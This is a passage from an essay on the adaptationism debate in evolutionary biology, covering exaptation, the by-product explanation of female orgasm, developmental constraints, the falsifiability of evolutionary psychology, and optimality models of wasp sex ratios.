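Their doubt is reasonable, but having no reason to prefer one solution does not show that the solutions are equally good. Biologists could test this by raising snails from each island on both islands. If the local snails did no better than the newcomers on either island, history would be enough to explain the difference.

### Old parts with new uses

The remaining alternative is that selection makes use of an existing part. Gould and Lewontin remark that even if blushing turns out to help people attract mates, this will not explain why blood is red. Gould and Vrba (1982) applied their term "exaptation" to all such parts, whether they previously had a different use or none.

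Darwin had already described an example in the skulls of young mammals. The joints between the unfused bones, called sutures, help the head pass through the birth canal, so they look like an adaptation for birth. Darwin inferred that sutures came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them, because young birds and reptiles also have sutures and only have to get out of a broken egg.

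Feathers may have changed use more than once before they served in flight. In a scenario that Gould and Vrba discuss without endorsing, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, and larger ones on the arms then helped them catch insects. The African black heron now also uses its wings to shade the shallow water where it fishes. Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, running dinosaur that had feathers and was ancestral to birds would show that feathers did not first evolve for flight. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly. That rules out flight as the original use, but it does not establish that feathers first served for warmth.

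Gould and Vrba's example of the spotted hyena is less settled. The female's clitoris is as large as the male's penis and can become erect, and her fused labia look like a scrotum. When clan members meet, they stand head to tail and sniff and lick each other's genitals. In 1972 Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, suggested that the female's organs had evolved for this ceremony, writing that he could imagine no other purpose for them. Gould and Vrba proposed instead that selection had favoured large, dominant females with high levels of androgens (male sex hormones), and that these hormones also altered the genitals.

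In 1979 Racey and Skinner reported equal androgen levels in male and female spotted hyenas. In two other hyena species, where females are not dominant and have ordinary genitals, females had much lower levels than males. The result supports a link between the hormones and the genitals but does not establish the order of events. As Gould and Vrba admitted, selection for conspicuous genitals might have raised the hormone levels, with the females' size and dominance as by-products.

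Not everyone sees a need for the term "exaptation." Penguins swim with wings that evolved from those of flying birds, and *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on Why Evolution Is True, treats this as ordinary adaptation of an existing part. According to the post, Gould and Vrba failed to persuade other biologists, although *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* describes exaptation as a normal textbook idea.

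The penguin objection does not apply to the cases Gould and Vrba cared about most, which were useful features that began with no use to the organism. They wanted a name for such features, and said they would not have written their paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation for something else. Some of the best candidates come from DNA, such as mobile elements, which are stretches that can move or copy themselves within a genome, often without helping their host. Koonin notes that an enzyme central to the vertebrate immune system evolved from one of them. He adds that mobile elements differ from spandrels because a genome could do without them, whereas a dome on arches must have its triangles.

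### A disputed by-product: the female orgasm

Biologists usually credit the anthropologist Donald Symons with proposing in 1979 that women can have orgasms because men do. In the usual version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, selection strongly favours orgasm in men because they do not reproduce without it. The tissue responsible forms early in the embryo, before the sexes differ, so women have it too. Supporters compare the female orgasm to male nipples, which men have because women need them. *Homology, female orgasm and the forgotten argument of Donald Symons* (2013) argues that biologists have misread Symons and that his explanation was different.

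The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defended this explanation in her 2005 book *The Case of the Female Orgasm*, which examined twenty evolutionary accounts of the trait. According to Diversity Reading List's entry on the book, she argued that most of the accounts lacked the necessary evidence or conflicted with the existing evidence, and that their proponents had simply assumed that orgasm must once have helped females reproduce.

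Lloyd relied heavily on data about how often women have orgasms during intercourse. Boston University's *Adaptation or happy coincidence?* cites Alfred Kinsey's 1953 finding that fewer than half of women always or almost always do, and later estimates of 30 to 40 per cent. These figures are a problem for Desmond Morris's suggestion that orgasm strengthens the bond between partners. Metapsychology's review of *The Case of the Female Orgasm* argues that selection should have made orgasm consistent if it had this function, so his hypothesis leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. John Alcock suggested that women have orgasms with considerate men, who are also likely to be good fathers. His account predicts that orgasm will be inconsistent, but it doesn't predict that about 35 per cent of women will always or never have one.

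Lloyd also argued that female orgasm would be universal if it were an adaptation. This argument is less convincing, because selection can favour a response that occurs only in some circumstances, as Alcock's account requires. How often women have orgasms during intercourse is also a separate question from how many can have them.

In other adaptive accounts, female orgasm directly affects conception. According to one, its contractions draw sperm into the uterus, so that women retain more sperm from men of high genetic quality. A review quoted in Salon's *What is the female orgasm for?* (2016) counted three studies against this effect and one in favour. The favourable study consisted of two experiments on the same woman and measured a change of pressure in the uterus, not the movement of sperm.

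*Evolution of female orgasm* agrees with Lloyd that no adaptive account has enough evidence, but does not accept that the trait is therefore a by-product. It disputes her standards for judging hypotheses and objects that her definition of orgasm leaves out how it feels. A later review by Puts, Dawood and Welling counts more than 50 papers published since her book and argues that many of their findings challenge her conclusions. Researchers have also proposed new adaptive explanations. *An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm* argues that orgasm is too complex to have evolved mainly to move sperm, and suggests that it encourages sex between genetically desirable partners.

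The by-product explanation has the advantage of starting from a well-established fact about embryos, while adaptive explanations depend on reproductive benefits that remain uncertain. But the failure of twenty adaptive explanations would not prove it right, and shared embryonic tissue explains only how women came to have the capacity for orgasm. Selection may have maintained or changed that capacity since. If researchers found that orgasms cause women to have more surviving children, selection would be acting on the trait now, even if it began as a by-product.

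### Are constraints rivals to selection or its background?

The by-product explanation of female orgasm relies on the constraint that male and female embryos develop from the same early tissues. Biologists disagree about whether constraints like this compete with selection as explanations. Gould and Lewontin thought they did. Biologists who build optimality models, which predict the trait value with the highest fitness, specify the constraints at the start and then ask which of the remaining options selection would favour. In their view, every adaptive explanation includes some constraints.

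The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resolves part of the disagreement with the philosopher Ron Amundson's 1994 distinction between constraints on form and constraints on adaptation. Under a constraint on form, an organism's development cannot produce a certain variant. Under a constraint on adaptation, the variant is possible, but a population would have to pass through less fit stages to reach it. Suppose some *Cerion* snails thicken their shells in one of the two known ways. If their development cannot produce the other kind of thick shell, selection cannot create it, and the constraint is on form. If they could reach it only through generations with thin, fragile shells, selection would prevent the change, and the constraint is on adaptation. Optimality models usually deal with constraints on adaptation, while biologists who study embryos are mostly interested in constraints on form.

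The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, whom Gould and Lewontin cite at length, described a probable constraint on form. Ridges, grooves and coloured lines recur in a branching, V-shaped pattern on the shells of molluscs and brachiopods. The pattern probably arises from the way the shell-making tissue grows, and simple computer simulations can reproduce it. In many clams the coloured pattern is hidden from other animals, because the clams live buried or have a thick layer over the shell. But in the flattened clam *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern forms translucent windows that let light through to algae living inside.

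Growth explains why the pattern is so widespread, and selection may explain why *Corculum* has windows in the right place, so the two explanations are compatible. They would compete if someone claimed that the hidden colours evolved as camouflage, and the growth constraint would then be the better explanation. Seilacher also observed that the pattern varies much less in species where it appears to have a use, as expected if selection acts on it only there. In the dispute over women's orgasms, the explanations do compete, because the adaptive accounts require direct selection on the trait and the by-product account does not.

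Some philosophers doubt that a constraint can explain anything, since it seems only to prevent things from happening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a more serious problem for absolute limits than for biases, which make some variants more likely to arise and so make some evolutionary outcomes more likely. In 2003 the philosopher Roger Sansom proposed comparing lineages that have a constraint with lineages that lack it. If the lineages are otherwise alike but evolve differently, the constraint has influenced the outcome.

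## Is it a fault to try another adaptive explanation when one fails?

Gould and Lewontin complained that when an adaptive explanation fails, biologists look for another one instead of asking whether the trait is an adaptation at all. Defenders of adaptationism answer that scientists in every field work this way, keeping a general theory that has served them well and revising the particular hypotheses they build on it.

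In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice kept Newton's theory and tried a new hypothesis when a prediction failed, with different results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. When Mercury strayed too, they supposed another unknown planet and named it Vulcan. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Mercury's orbit was explained only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. It was reasonable to try a new hypothesis within the old theory both times, but the old theory was good enough only for Uranus.

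### The case for persistence

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied to Gould and Lewontin in 1983. He thought biologists should first try to explain a trait by selection, test other adaptive explanations if the first fails, and tentatively attribute the trait to chance only when all of them have failed. He argued that almost any change might have happened by chance but nobody can prove that it did, whereas biologists can establish selection as the probable cause by showing that it would favour the trait. Mayr also pointed out that physiologists have always asked what organs are for. Without that question, he wrote, we would probably still not know the functions of the thymus, spleen, pituitary and pineal.

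Neither argument fully supports Mayr's conclusion. A physiologist can discover what the thymus does, and so establish its current utility, without assuming anything about why it evolved. Mayr's rule also leaves chance as the only alternative to selection on the trait itself. But if a larger brain evolved as a by-product of a larger body, it did not evolve by chance, and breeding experiments can provide evidence that the two traits are connected. Finally, a biologist who must rule out every adaptive explanation first may never consider other kinds, because people can always invent another adaptive one.

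Comparing organisms with machines gives a better reason to try another adaptive explanation. *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design* (Downes 2015) credits Daniel Dennett with bringing the term "reverse engineering" into discussions of evolution. A reverse engineer works out how a mechanism is designed from the tasks it performs. If her first guess about a lever's purpose is wrong, she tries another, because most parts of a machine have some purpose. The same approach makes sense for an eye or a wing, where many parts work together, but less sense for a chin, because nobody knows in advance that a chin has a purpose.

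Queller (1995), a biologist who studies social insects, defended adaptationists with a parody, *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*. He wanted to show how far a writer can get with the wordplay, ridicule and political insinuation that he saw in Gould and Lewontin's 1979 paper. His spaniel is the dog in an old record company's trademark, which listens to its master's voice on a gramophone. In the parody, the dog stands for Gould and Lewontin and the voice belongs to Karl Marx. Queller also turns the comparison with Dr Pangloss against them, because Pangloss explains his syphilis as a by-product that came along with chocolate and never calls it useful.

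Queller argues that "storytelling" is a rude name for proposing hypotheses. In 1966 the biologist George Williams discredited the habit of explaining behaviour by its benefit to the group. Biologists could now explain social behaviour by its benefit to individuals and their relatives, and Queller compares the following years to a gold rush, in which prospectors were too busy staking claims to test what they had found. He admits that some hypotheses of the 1970s came "without much of a bow towards the evidence". But he argues that testing takes time and that biologists deserve some patience, since they have millions of species to study and even physicists have trouble keeping up with a few quarks.

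This excuses a delay in testing a hypothesis, but not accepting it before it is tested. Queller adds that many adaptive hypotheses have turned out to be right, but he does not count the ones that failed.

Queller also reports that many later authors who cite the 1979 paper mention its non-adaptive alternatives, explain why these do not work in their own case, and settle on an adaptive explanation. He thinks this suggests that the alternatives have been less productive. But some of these authors may have mentioned the alternatives only as a formality. Finding out would require checking whether each author made an observation that could have favoured a by-product explanation.

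### Lakatos's test for a revision

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to distinguish a sound revision from an evasion. He held that scientists in a research programme share core assumptions, which they shield from refutation with a "protective belt" of more specific hypotheses. When predictions fail, they change these hypotheses. A change counts as progress if the revised theory predicts something new and observations later confirm it. A change that only accommodates the failed prediction is an evasion. For example, astronomers proposed an unknown planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and observers then found Neptune near the predicted position. Astronomers also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but no such planet was found.

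In *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, a review in *American Psychologist*, Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) apply Lakatos's account to evolutionary psychology, which explains the human mind as a product of natural selection. Their example of a good revision comes from research on how people compete for partners by their co-author David Buss, a leading figure in the field. In 1990 Buss and a colleague predicted that spreading rumours of a rival's promiscuity would always harm the rival's chances. In the revised version, the effect depends on what kind of relationship the potential partner wants. Such rumours should harm a woman's chances with men who want a lasting relationship and value fidelity, but may make her more attractive to men who want a brief one.

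According to Costello and colleagues, a 1996 study by David Schmitt and Buss supported this distinction. The revision therefore passes, since it made a claim about brief relationships that contradicted the original prediction. Buss and Schmitt had published a theory of short-term and long-term mating in 1993, so they did not invent the difference to fit the new results. But the result is better evidence about how people choose partners than about evolution. A man who wants a faithful partner has an obvious reason to avoid someone with a reputation for infidelity, whether or not selection produced a special mechanism for doing so.

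The review uses an imaginary follower of Lamarck to illustrate a revision that fails. An experimenter alters a trait and finds that the offspring do not inherit the alteration. The Lamarckian answers that organisms pass on only changes that arise from within. He has withdrawn the failed prediction without offering a new one that anyone could check.

Real cases are harder to judge. Biosocial role theory, a rival account, attributes many psychological differences between the sexes to social roles. Its supporters predicted that these differences would shrink as societies became more equal, but several turned out to be larger in more equal countries. Some scholars then suggested that these countries have stronger gender stereotypes. Costello and colleagues consider this a revision of the bad kind. They object that it has yet to produce a new prediction, and that the stereotypes may result from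 the differences.

This verdict comes from the theory's opponents and seems too harsh. The revision implies that among countries with similar wealth and equality, those with stronger stereotypes should have larger differences. Researchers can test this because they can measure stereotypes. Evolutionary psychologists explain the same finding by saying that people in rich, equal countries are freer to follow their inclinations. They need to say whether smaller differences would have counted against their explanation.

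### When circular-looking reasoning is sound

A single failed prediction rarely settles whether to give up an explanation. Olson and Arroyo-Santos point out that biologists mostly make statistical predictions, of the form "if this is true, that should be common". When such a prediction fails, the hypothesis becomes less likely but is not logically refuted. They conclude that biologists are wrong to describe their work as falsification as the philosopher Karl Popper understood it, in which scientists deduce consequences from a theory and reject the theory if one is false.

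In their view, biologists instead reason from the evidence to whatever would best explain it, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. This can look circular, because the evidence for an explanation is also what it explains. For example, astronomers found that the atmosphere of the planet GJ 1214b left no distinct features in the infrared light they measured, and inferred that the planet has clouds, which would explain the featureless light. Explanations of the giraffe's neck by selection have the same structure.

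Olson and Arroyo-Santos argue that an adaptive explanation depends less on such reasoning as other evidence accumulates. They distinguish three sources of evidence, each of which fills gaps left by the others. Their strongest example is the explanation that fins and streamlined bodies are adaptations for swimming.

| Source of evidence | What it adds in the case of fins | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
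| Comparing species | Squid, whales and fish have fins and streamlined bodies, although they are not close relatives | Whether offspring inherited the differences, and whether these affected fitness |
| Studying variation within a species | Goldfish breeds have inherited differences in body and fin shape, and these go with differences in performance | Whether the same process shaped whole groups over millions of years |
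| Modelling the best design | Fluid mechanics explains why some shapes perform better in water | Whether selection produced the match between the model and the animal |

Combining sources of evidence helps because they can be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a biologist gives even odds that a trait is an adaptation, then makes an observation that is four times as likely if the trait is an adaptation as if it isn't. The probability rises to 80%. Three such observations, each open to different errors, raise the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, the second and third add little.

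Non-adaptive explanations need the same support as adaptive ones. Suppose no species in a related group has both a large body and a small head. An adaptationist may infer from this absence that such animals would be unfit, while a biologist who favours constraints may infer that development cannot produce them. Olson and Arroyo-Santos regard both explanations as just-so stories until someone studies the embryos, or tries to breed the missing form and measures how well it performs.

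### Testing explanations of human behaviour

Critics make the charge most often against explanations of human behaviour, for which much of this evidence is hard to get. If only humans have a trait, such as language, biologists cannot compare species that evolved it separately. If everyone has it, they cannot compare the fitness of people with and without it. They also cannot ethically run selective breeding experiments on people.

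Evolutionary psychologists often study traits of this kind. As Downes explains, the field's best-known school holds that the mind contains many special-purpose programs, which evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. These programs need not be useful today, and they should be much the same in everyone. One proposed program makes men prefer women whose waist measures about 0.7 times their hips, supposedly because that ratio is a sign of fertility.

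Costello and colleagues aim to show that researchers can still refute hypotheses about such programs. They require a hypothesis to lead to a definite prediction that obtainable evidence could contradict, and to be false if the prediction is false. They say many academics doubt that the field meets this standard, and cite a survey in which 111 academics gave the claim that its theories are unfalsifiable an average rating of 2.89 on a five-point scale. That is close to the midpoint, which suggests divided opinion more than widespread rejection. The review then describes three hypotheses that Costello and colleagues consider refuted.

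According to the dual-mating hypothesis, women want a committed partner who will provide for their children, but can also gain from brief affairs with men who have better genes. An affair can lead to pregnancy only on fertile days, so women should be more attracted on those days to presumed signs of good genes, such as a masculine face. Early studies found this shift in preference. In 2014, one analysis of 50 studies found small shifts when women judged men as short-term partners, but another, of 58 studies, found no significant effect.

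Early researchers relied on women's reports of where they were in their cycle, but later ones used hormone tests. A study of 584 women found no link between fertility and a preference for masculine faces. Another, of 157 women, found that they rated men as more attractive on fertile days, regardless of how masculine the men were. In 2023 some of the hypothesis's originators conceded that the early claims had been too bold, but they still doubted that women's preferences never shift. The hypothesis is much weaker than it was, but their conclusion fits the evidence better than the word "falsified", which the review sometimes uses.

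The mate deprivation hypothesis holds that selection made men more likely to commit rape when they have no other way to reproduce. It predicts more sexual violence by men with little money and few partners. In 1996 Martin Lalumière and colleagues asked 156 young heterosexual men about their sexual history, their expected income and whether they had ever used force to obtain sex. Expected income was unrelated to whether men reported using force, and men with more consensual partners were more likely to report it. Two later studies had similar results. Men may answer such questions dishonestly, but that would explain the result only if men with few partners did so more often.

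The third hypothesis comes from E. O. Wilson, who suggested in 1975 that genes associated with male homosexuality could persist if gay men helped their relatives raise more children. A man shares about half his genes with a child and a quarter with a niece or nephew, so he would have to help add two nieces or nephews for every child he did not have. Nobody has found help on anything near that scale. Some studies found unusually helpful uncles among the fa'afafine of Samoa, who are born male, are attracted to men and typically live in a feminine role. But studies in Canada, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States found that gay men did not invest more in their relatives' children than straight men did, and one found that they gave their siblings less money.

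### Did anyone consider the alternatives?

The review appeared with two commentaries. Its lead author, quoted in *Evolutionary psychology is unfalsifiable?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026), says that both accept that the field's hypotheses are falsifiable. In one of them, *Components of evolutionary psychology are falsifiable*, Moore (2025) objects that falsifiable hypotheses are not enough to make a good theory. Moore says that evolutionary psychologists, following Lakatos, protect their core assumption, that many of the mechanisms behind human behaviour evolved by natural selection, while giving up hypotheses that depend on it. Costello and colleagues describe the practice in much the same way but regard it as normal science. Moore thinks that most human behaviour probably needs no evolutionary explanation.

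Refuting individual hypotheses also doesn't fully answer Gould and Lewontin's complaint, because a researcher could abandon ten adaptive explanations without ever considering that the trait might be a by-product. In 2015 Elisabeth Lloyd traced this problem to the question many researchers start with. "What is the function of this trait?" can only be answered with a function. Researchers who instead ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait can also answer that it is a by-product, an explanation that can have its own evidence.

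Lloyd found an example in the dispute over female orgasm. David Barash, who had studied the bluebirds, described the by-product explanation as a "null hypothesis", the possibility that the trait is not a direct product of evolution. Lloyd objected that this treats the by-product explanation as the fallback if adaptive explanations fail, even though the shared embryonic tissues are positive evidence for it.

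Her criticism fits some of the review's cases better than others. Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer's book presented the mate deprivation hypothesis, but it also discussed the idea that rape is a by-product of other features of male psychology. The surveys of men's sexual history count against mate deprivation, but they did not test the remaining adaptive explanations against the by-product explanation. The failure of Wilson's hypothesis about male homosexuality did lead researchers to a different kind of explanation. According to Costello and colleagues, the leading idea is now that the genes involved increase the fitness of female relatives who carry them. If that is right, selection favours the genes for their effect in women, and homosexuality in men is a by-product.

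Downes wants researchers to consider a wider range of causes. He favours biological explanations of behaviour, but thinks researchers should turn to complex mental mechanisms only after ruling out simpler causes, such as hormones or scent. He also notes that other biologists already do without special-purpose programs. Behavioural ecologists explain much human behaviour by evolution, and developmental psychobiologists emphasise how individuals grow up.

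Even when an impressive prediction succeeds, the explanation behind it needs to be compared with others. Costello and colleagues describe a study in which researchers reasoned that, because pregnancy strains the lower back, men should prefer women whose spines curve enough to carry the load safely. The researchers took the best angle, 45.5 degrees, from the orthopaedic literature and altered the curve in pictures of women. Men gave the highest ratings to the pictures closest to that angle. The prediction was risky because men could have preferred any other curve. But if most women's spines curve by about 45 degrees, men who like typical bodies would choose the same pictures. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look for a population in which the typical angle differs from the safest one.

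## Can an optimality model turn out wrong?

An optimality model uses an adaptive explanation to predict a number that biologists can check. Someone who thinks that giraffes have long necks for reaching high leaves can calculate which length would serve them best and compare it with the necks of real giraffes. If the real necks are much shorter, something in the model is wrong. But every model rests on several assumptions, and biologists disagree about which of them a failed prediction can count against.

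### What goes into a model

The biologist begins with the options, here a range of neck lengths. She then chooses a currency, the quantity she assumes selection maximises. Ideally this is fitness, but counting a giraffe's descendants takes decades, so she might use the energy it gets from leaves each day. Rice (2012) points out in *Optimality Explanations* that most models rely on such a stand-in. She also specifies the constraints, the facts that limit the animal, such as a longer neck needing a stronger heart to pump blood to the head.

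She also has to make assumptions about inheritance. Modellers often assume that each animal has a single parent and takes after it exactly, and that the population is infinite, so that drift has no effect. These assumptions are false of giraffes but often harmless. They can matter if the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, one from each parent. When two such animals breed, about half of their young inherit two copies of the same version, so selection cannot make every animal the best type. Orzack and Sober use this case in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism* in preparing a test of adaptationism as a whole. A later mutation may make it possible for every animal to be the best type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman showed in 2001 how a population can reach the optimum in the long run if the right mutations arise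 and the environment stays stable.

John Maynard Smith, a leading builder of optimality models, argued in 1978 that modellers take for granted that nature optimises, and test only whether they have found the right options, currency, constraints and rules of inheritance. He made the same case with Geoffrey Parker in 1990. On this view, if giraffes' necks are shorter than predicted, the modeller has overlooked something, perhaps the difficulty of drinking with a long neck.

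A particular model can therefore turn out wrong, but the modeller protects the general idea behind it, as Lakatos said researchers do with their core assumptions. If no failed model would count against the claim that nature optimises, then a successful one cannot count for much in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics would sometimes take the same failure as evidence against selection. An optimality model at least gives both sides a definite failure to argue about, which a purely verbal story seldom does.

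### The best share of sons

For many traits, the best option depends on what other animals do. Biologists then look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly the whole population follows it. The ratio of sons to daughters is the classic case. In a large population whose members mate freely, a mother does better producing sons if other mothers produce mostly daughters, because each son will have many mates. The reverse is true when most offspring are sons. Neither sex has the advantage when both are equally common, so parents should invest equally in the two.

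In 1967 William Hamilton modelled what should happen when brothers compete with one another for mates. *Density-dependent dispersal promotes female-biased sex allocation in viscous populations* summarises his model as a population divided into groups of n unrelated mothers, whose offspring mate within the group before the mated daughters leave to breed elsewhere. Many small wasps live roughly like this, laying their eggs in another insect or in a fig, where the offspring hatch and mate. If only one mother lays there, she needs only enough sons to mate with her daughters, since any more would take matings from their brothers.

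Suppose all mothers lay the same number of eggs. One mother makes a share x of hers sons, and each of the other n − 1 mothers makes a share y. Her fitness, W, is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with, both counted per egg she lays:

W = (1 − x) + [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)] · x / [x + (n − 1)y]

The first term is her daughters. The first pair of square brackets contains all the females in the group, and the fraction after it is her sons' share of all the males.

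At the stable share, a mother gains nothing by producing slightly more or fewer sons than the others. Differentiating W with respect to x and then setting x equal to y gives

−1 − 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − y)/(ny) = 0

Each term has a simple meaning. An extra son costs her a daughter, which is the −1. It also leaves one female fewer in the group, and her sons would have had a 1/n chance of mating with that female. In return, her sons take matings from the sons of the other mothers, which is the last term. Costs and gains balance when

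y = (n − 1)/(2n)

The stable share of sons is 25% for two mothers and 45% for ten, and it approaches half as the group grows.

An example with two mothers, each laying 100 eggs, shows why the result is stable. If both lay 25 sons, each has 75 daughters and her sons mate with 75 of the 150 females, which gives her a score of 150. If one of them lays 50 sons instead, her score falls to 133, and if she lays 10, it falls to 137. Both mothers would score 180 if each laid only 10 sons, but either could then raise her own score to 193 by laying 25. The "optimal" share of sons is the one that selection can maintain among rivals, and it may leave all of them worse off than they could have been.

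The simple result needs a correction for wasps because male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs and so have no father. When brothers mate with sisters, mothers in the next generation are more closely related to their daughters but no more closely related to their sons, so the correction gives daughters more weight. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give Hamilton's correction, which multiplies the simple result by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1).

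| Mothers laying together | Share of sons, simple model | Share of sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough to mate | Just enough to mate |
| 2 | 25% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| 5 | 40% | 37.9% |
| 10 | 45% | 43.8% |

This version assumes that every group has the same number of mothers. In nature the number varies, and a wasp's inbreeding depends on how many mothers usually lay together. Edward Allen Herre, who studied fig wasps, therefore used the typical number for each species in the correction. His formula also predicts that two mothers sharing a fig will lay about 23% sons in a species where the typical number is 3.25, but about 18% where it is 1.16, because the second species is more inbred.

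### Do real wasps follow the formula?

In 1980 John Werren published an early test with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. When a female lays in a pupa that another female has already used, her best share of sons depends on how many eggs she adds. Suppose the first female left 10 sons and 90 daughters. By the simple formula, a second female with only 10 eggs should lay nothing but sons, because they would get half of the matings with the 90 daughters. With 50 eggs she should lay about 17 sons, or 35%, and with 100 eggs about 22. As predicted, Werren's females laid mostly sons when they added few eggs, and the share of sons fell as they added more.

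This pattern would be hard to guess without the model, so it is better evidence than a bias towards daughters would be. A general shortage of males might have many causes, but few of them would make the same female lay nearly all sons in one pupa and mostly daughters in another.

A different prediction failed in the same species. Since inbreeding makes daughters more valuable, a female that has mated with her brother should lay fewer sons than one that has mated with a stranger. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, found no such difference. Perhaps a female cannot tell whether her mate was her brother. Adding that information constraint to the model would require separate evidence, for example from testing whether females respond differently to brothers in any other way.

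Fig wasps provide many more cases. One or a few females crawl into a fig through a tiny opening, often losing their wings on the way. They lay one egg per flower, and in many species they die inside. Their offspring mate in the fig, and the sons chew a tunnel that the daughters use to leave. A researcher who opens the fig just before the daughters leave can count both the dead mothers and the offspring.

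Greeff and Kjellberg collected 36 data sets on 25 species. The share of sons nearly always moved in the predicted direction. Only 2 of 33 data sets showed a fall when a second mother was present. Some studies, including Herre's, also suggest that more inbred species lay fewer sons, as his formula predicts. The actual percentages fit less well. The average share of sons was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two mothers and 4.3 points below with three. In figs with three mothers, 17 of 20 species had fewer sons than predicted.

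Hamilton himself noticed a misfit in his data on fig wasps and concluded that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified". Since then, biologists have proposed about ten reasons why fig wasps might have too few sons. For example, a second mother may enter after the first has finished, or two species that look alike may share a fig without the researcher knowing. A list this long is open to Gould and Lewontin's complaint about endless replacements, but researchers can test most of these reasons with evidence other than the sex ratio.

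Larval deaths are a good example, because the model predicts the sex ratio of eggs while researchers usually count adults. In *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, one study estimated that 23% of male larvae and 4% of female larvae die. If mothers laid exactly the predicted 21.4% sons, these deaths would lower the share among adults to about 18%, which is enough to account for the average shortfall for two mothers. But in a related species females die more often than males, which would make the misfit worse. Higher male mortality is therefore a good explanation only where someone has measured it.

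The wasps may also follow a much simpler rule than the one in the model. Fig wasps tend to lay most of their sons before their daughters. If several mothers share a fig and it runs out of flowers, each has to stop early and lays fewer daughters, so the share of sons rises without any mother adjusting it. Greeff and Kjellberg looked at 12 species in which mothers lay fewer daughters when they share a fig. In seven of them, the number of sons per mother stayed about the same when a second mother was present.

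This rule cannot be the whole explanation for every species. In one experiment, researchers put an intact female in a fig with females whose egg-laying organs they had cut off. In another, on a different species, they irradiated the extra females so that their eggs would not develop. In both cases only one mother produced young, yet she laid more sons than she would have alone, which shows that females of these two species respond to the presence of other females.

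Laying sons first can be useful, because a female that has to stop early will at least have left some males. *Kradibia tentacularis* even starts again with mostly sons when it enters a second fig. This behaviour probably existed before it had a use there, even though it looks like an adaptation to using several figs. When researchers moved females of another species to a second fig, which that species never enters in nature, the females also started again with sons.

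A model can also fail when the average matches its prediction. Suppose half the females in figs with two mothers lay 10% sons and the other half lay 32%. The average is 21%, almost exactly as predicted, although no female behaves as predicted. Steven Orzack has long made this objection to studies of fig wasps. In 1991 he and his colleagues used genetic markers to tell apart the offspring of individual *Nasonia* females that had laid together. Some strains from a single wild population laid more sons as the number of mothers grew, while others from the same population hardly responded.

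We should expect some variation even if selection is strong. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that a female who lays 210 eggs in a fig with one other mother does best with 45 sons, but that any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. The best number also depends on what the other mother does. In a large population and a constant environment, selection would eliminate even these slightly inferior strategies, but figs and companions vary too much for one strategy to be best everywhere. This could explain small differences between females, but not why some strains of *Nasonia* ignored their companions. Nobody has tested whether the variation among fig wasps is inherited.

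The model also predicts that a mother who is alone will lay just enough sons, but it doesn't specify how many that is. Lone fig wasp mothers lay about 12% sons on average, and biologists have tended to assume that this is the number needed. Larger broods suggest that one male for every 24 females, or 4%, may be enough. But the sons also have to dig an exit. In *Kradibia tentacularis*, a single male opens one 63% of the time, and four males do so 89% of the time. Unless researchers measure what the males have to do, they can count any share of sons they find as "just enough".

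### The wasps that would not lay sons

*Melittobia* wasps seemed to refute the formula. They also lay their eggs on the pupae of other insects, and their young mate there. But in the laboratory only about 2% of their offspring were male, no matter how many mothers laid eggs together. The corrected formula gives 41% males for seven mothers, which is close to the average number in one wild population of *Melittobia australica*.

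Researchers considered several explanations that might rescue the formula, including that males killed so many rivals that extra sons would be wasted, and that brothers and sisters preferred each other as mates. No test in *Melittobia* supported the second idea. *Inexplicably female biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps* reported in 2014 that the rate of inbreeding was what random mating within each group would produce, and that females who produced 10% or 20% sons had higher fitness than females who produced the usual share. By that measure, the model was right that a larger share of sons would increase a female's fitness, but the wasps did not usually produce one.

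Abe and Pannebakker (2017), in *Development of microsatellite markers and estimation of inbreeding frequency*, used DNA to estimate that 87% of matings in one Japanese population and more than 99% in another were between siblings. These figures were higher than expected from the number of mothers on each host. One possible explanation is that mothers sharing a host were often related, although Hamilton's model assumes they are unrelated.

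Abe, Iritani and colleagues (2021) then studied wild wasps in *A solution to a sex ratio puzzle in Melittobia wasps*. Their host was a bee that nests in bamboo canes. Some females walk to another pupa in the same nest, while others fly to a distant nest. The females that stayed close laid almost only daughters, however many laid together. Those that had travelled far laid more sons when other mothers were present, as the original model predicts. DNA showed that mothers laying near where they hatched were close relatives, while those that had travelled were not.

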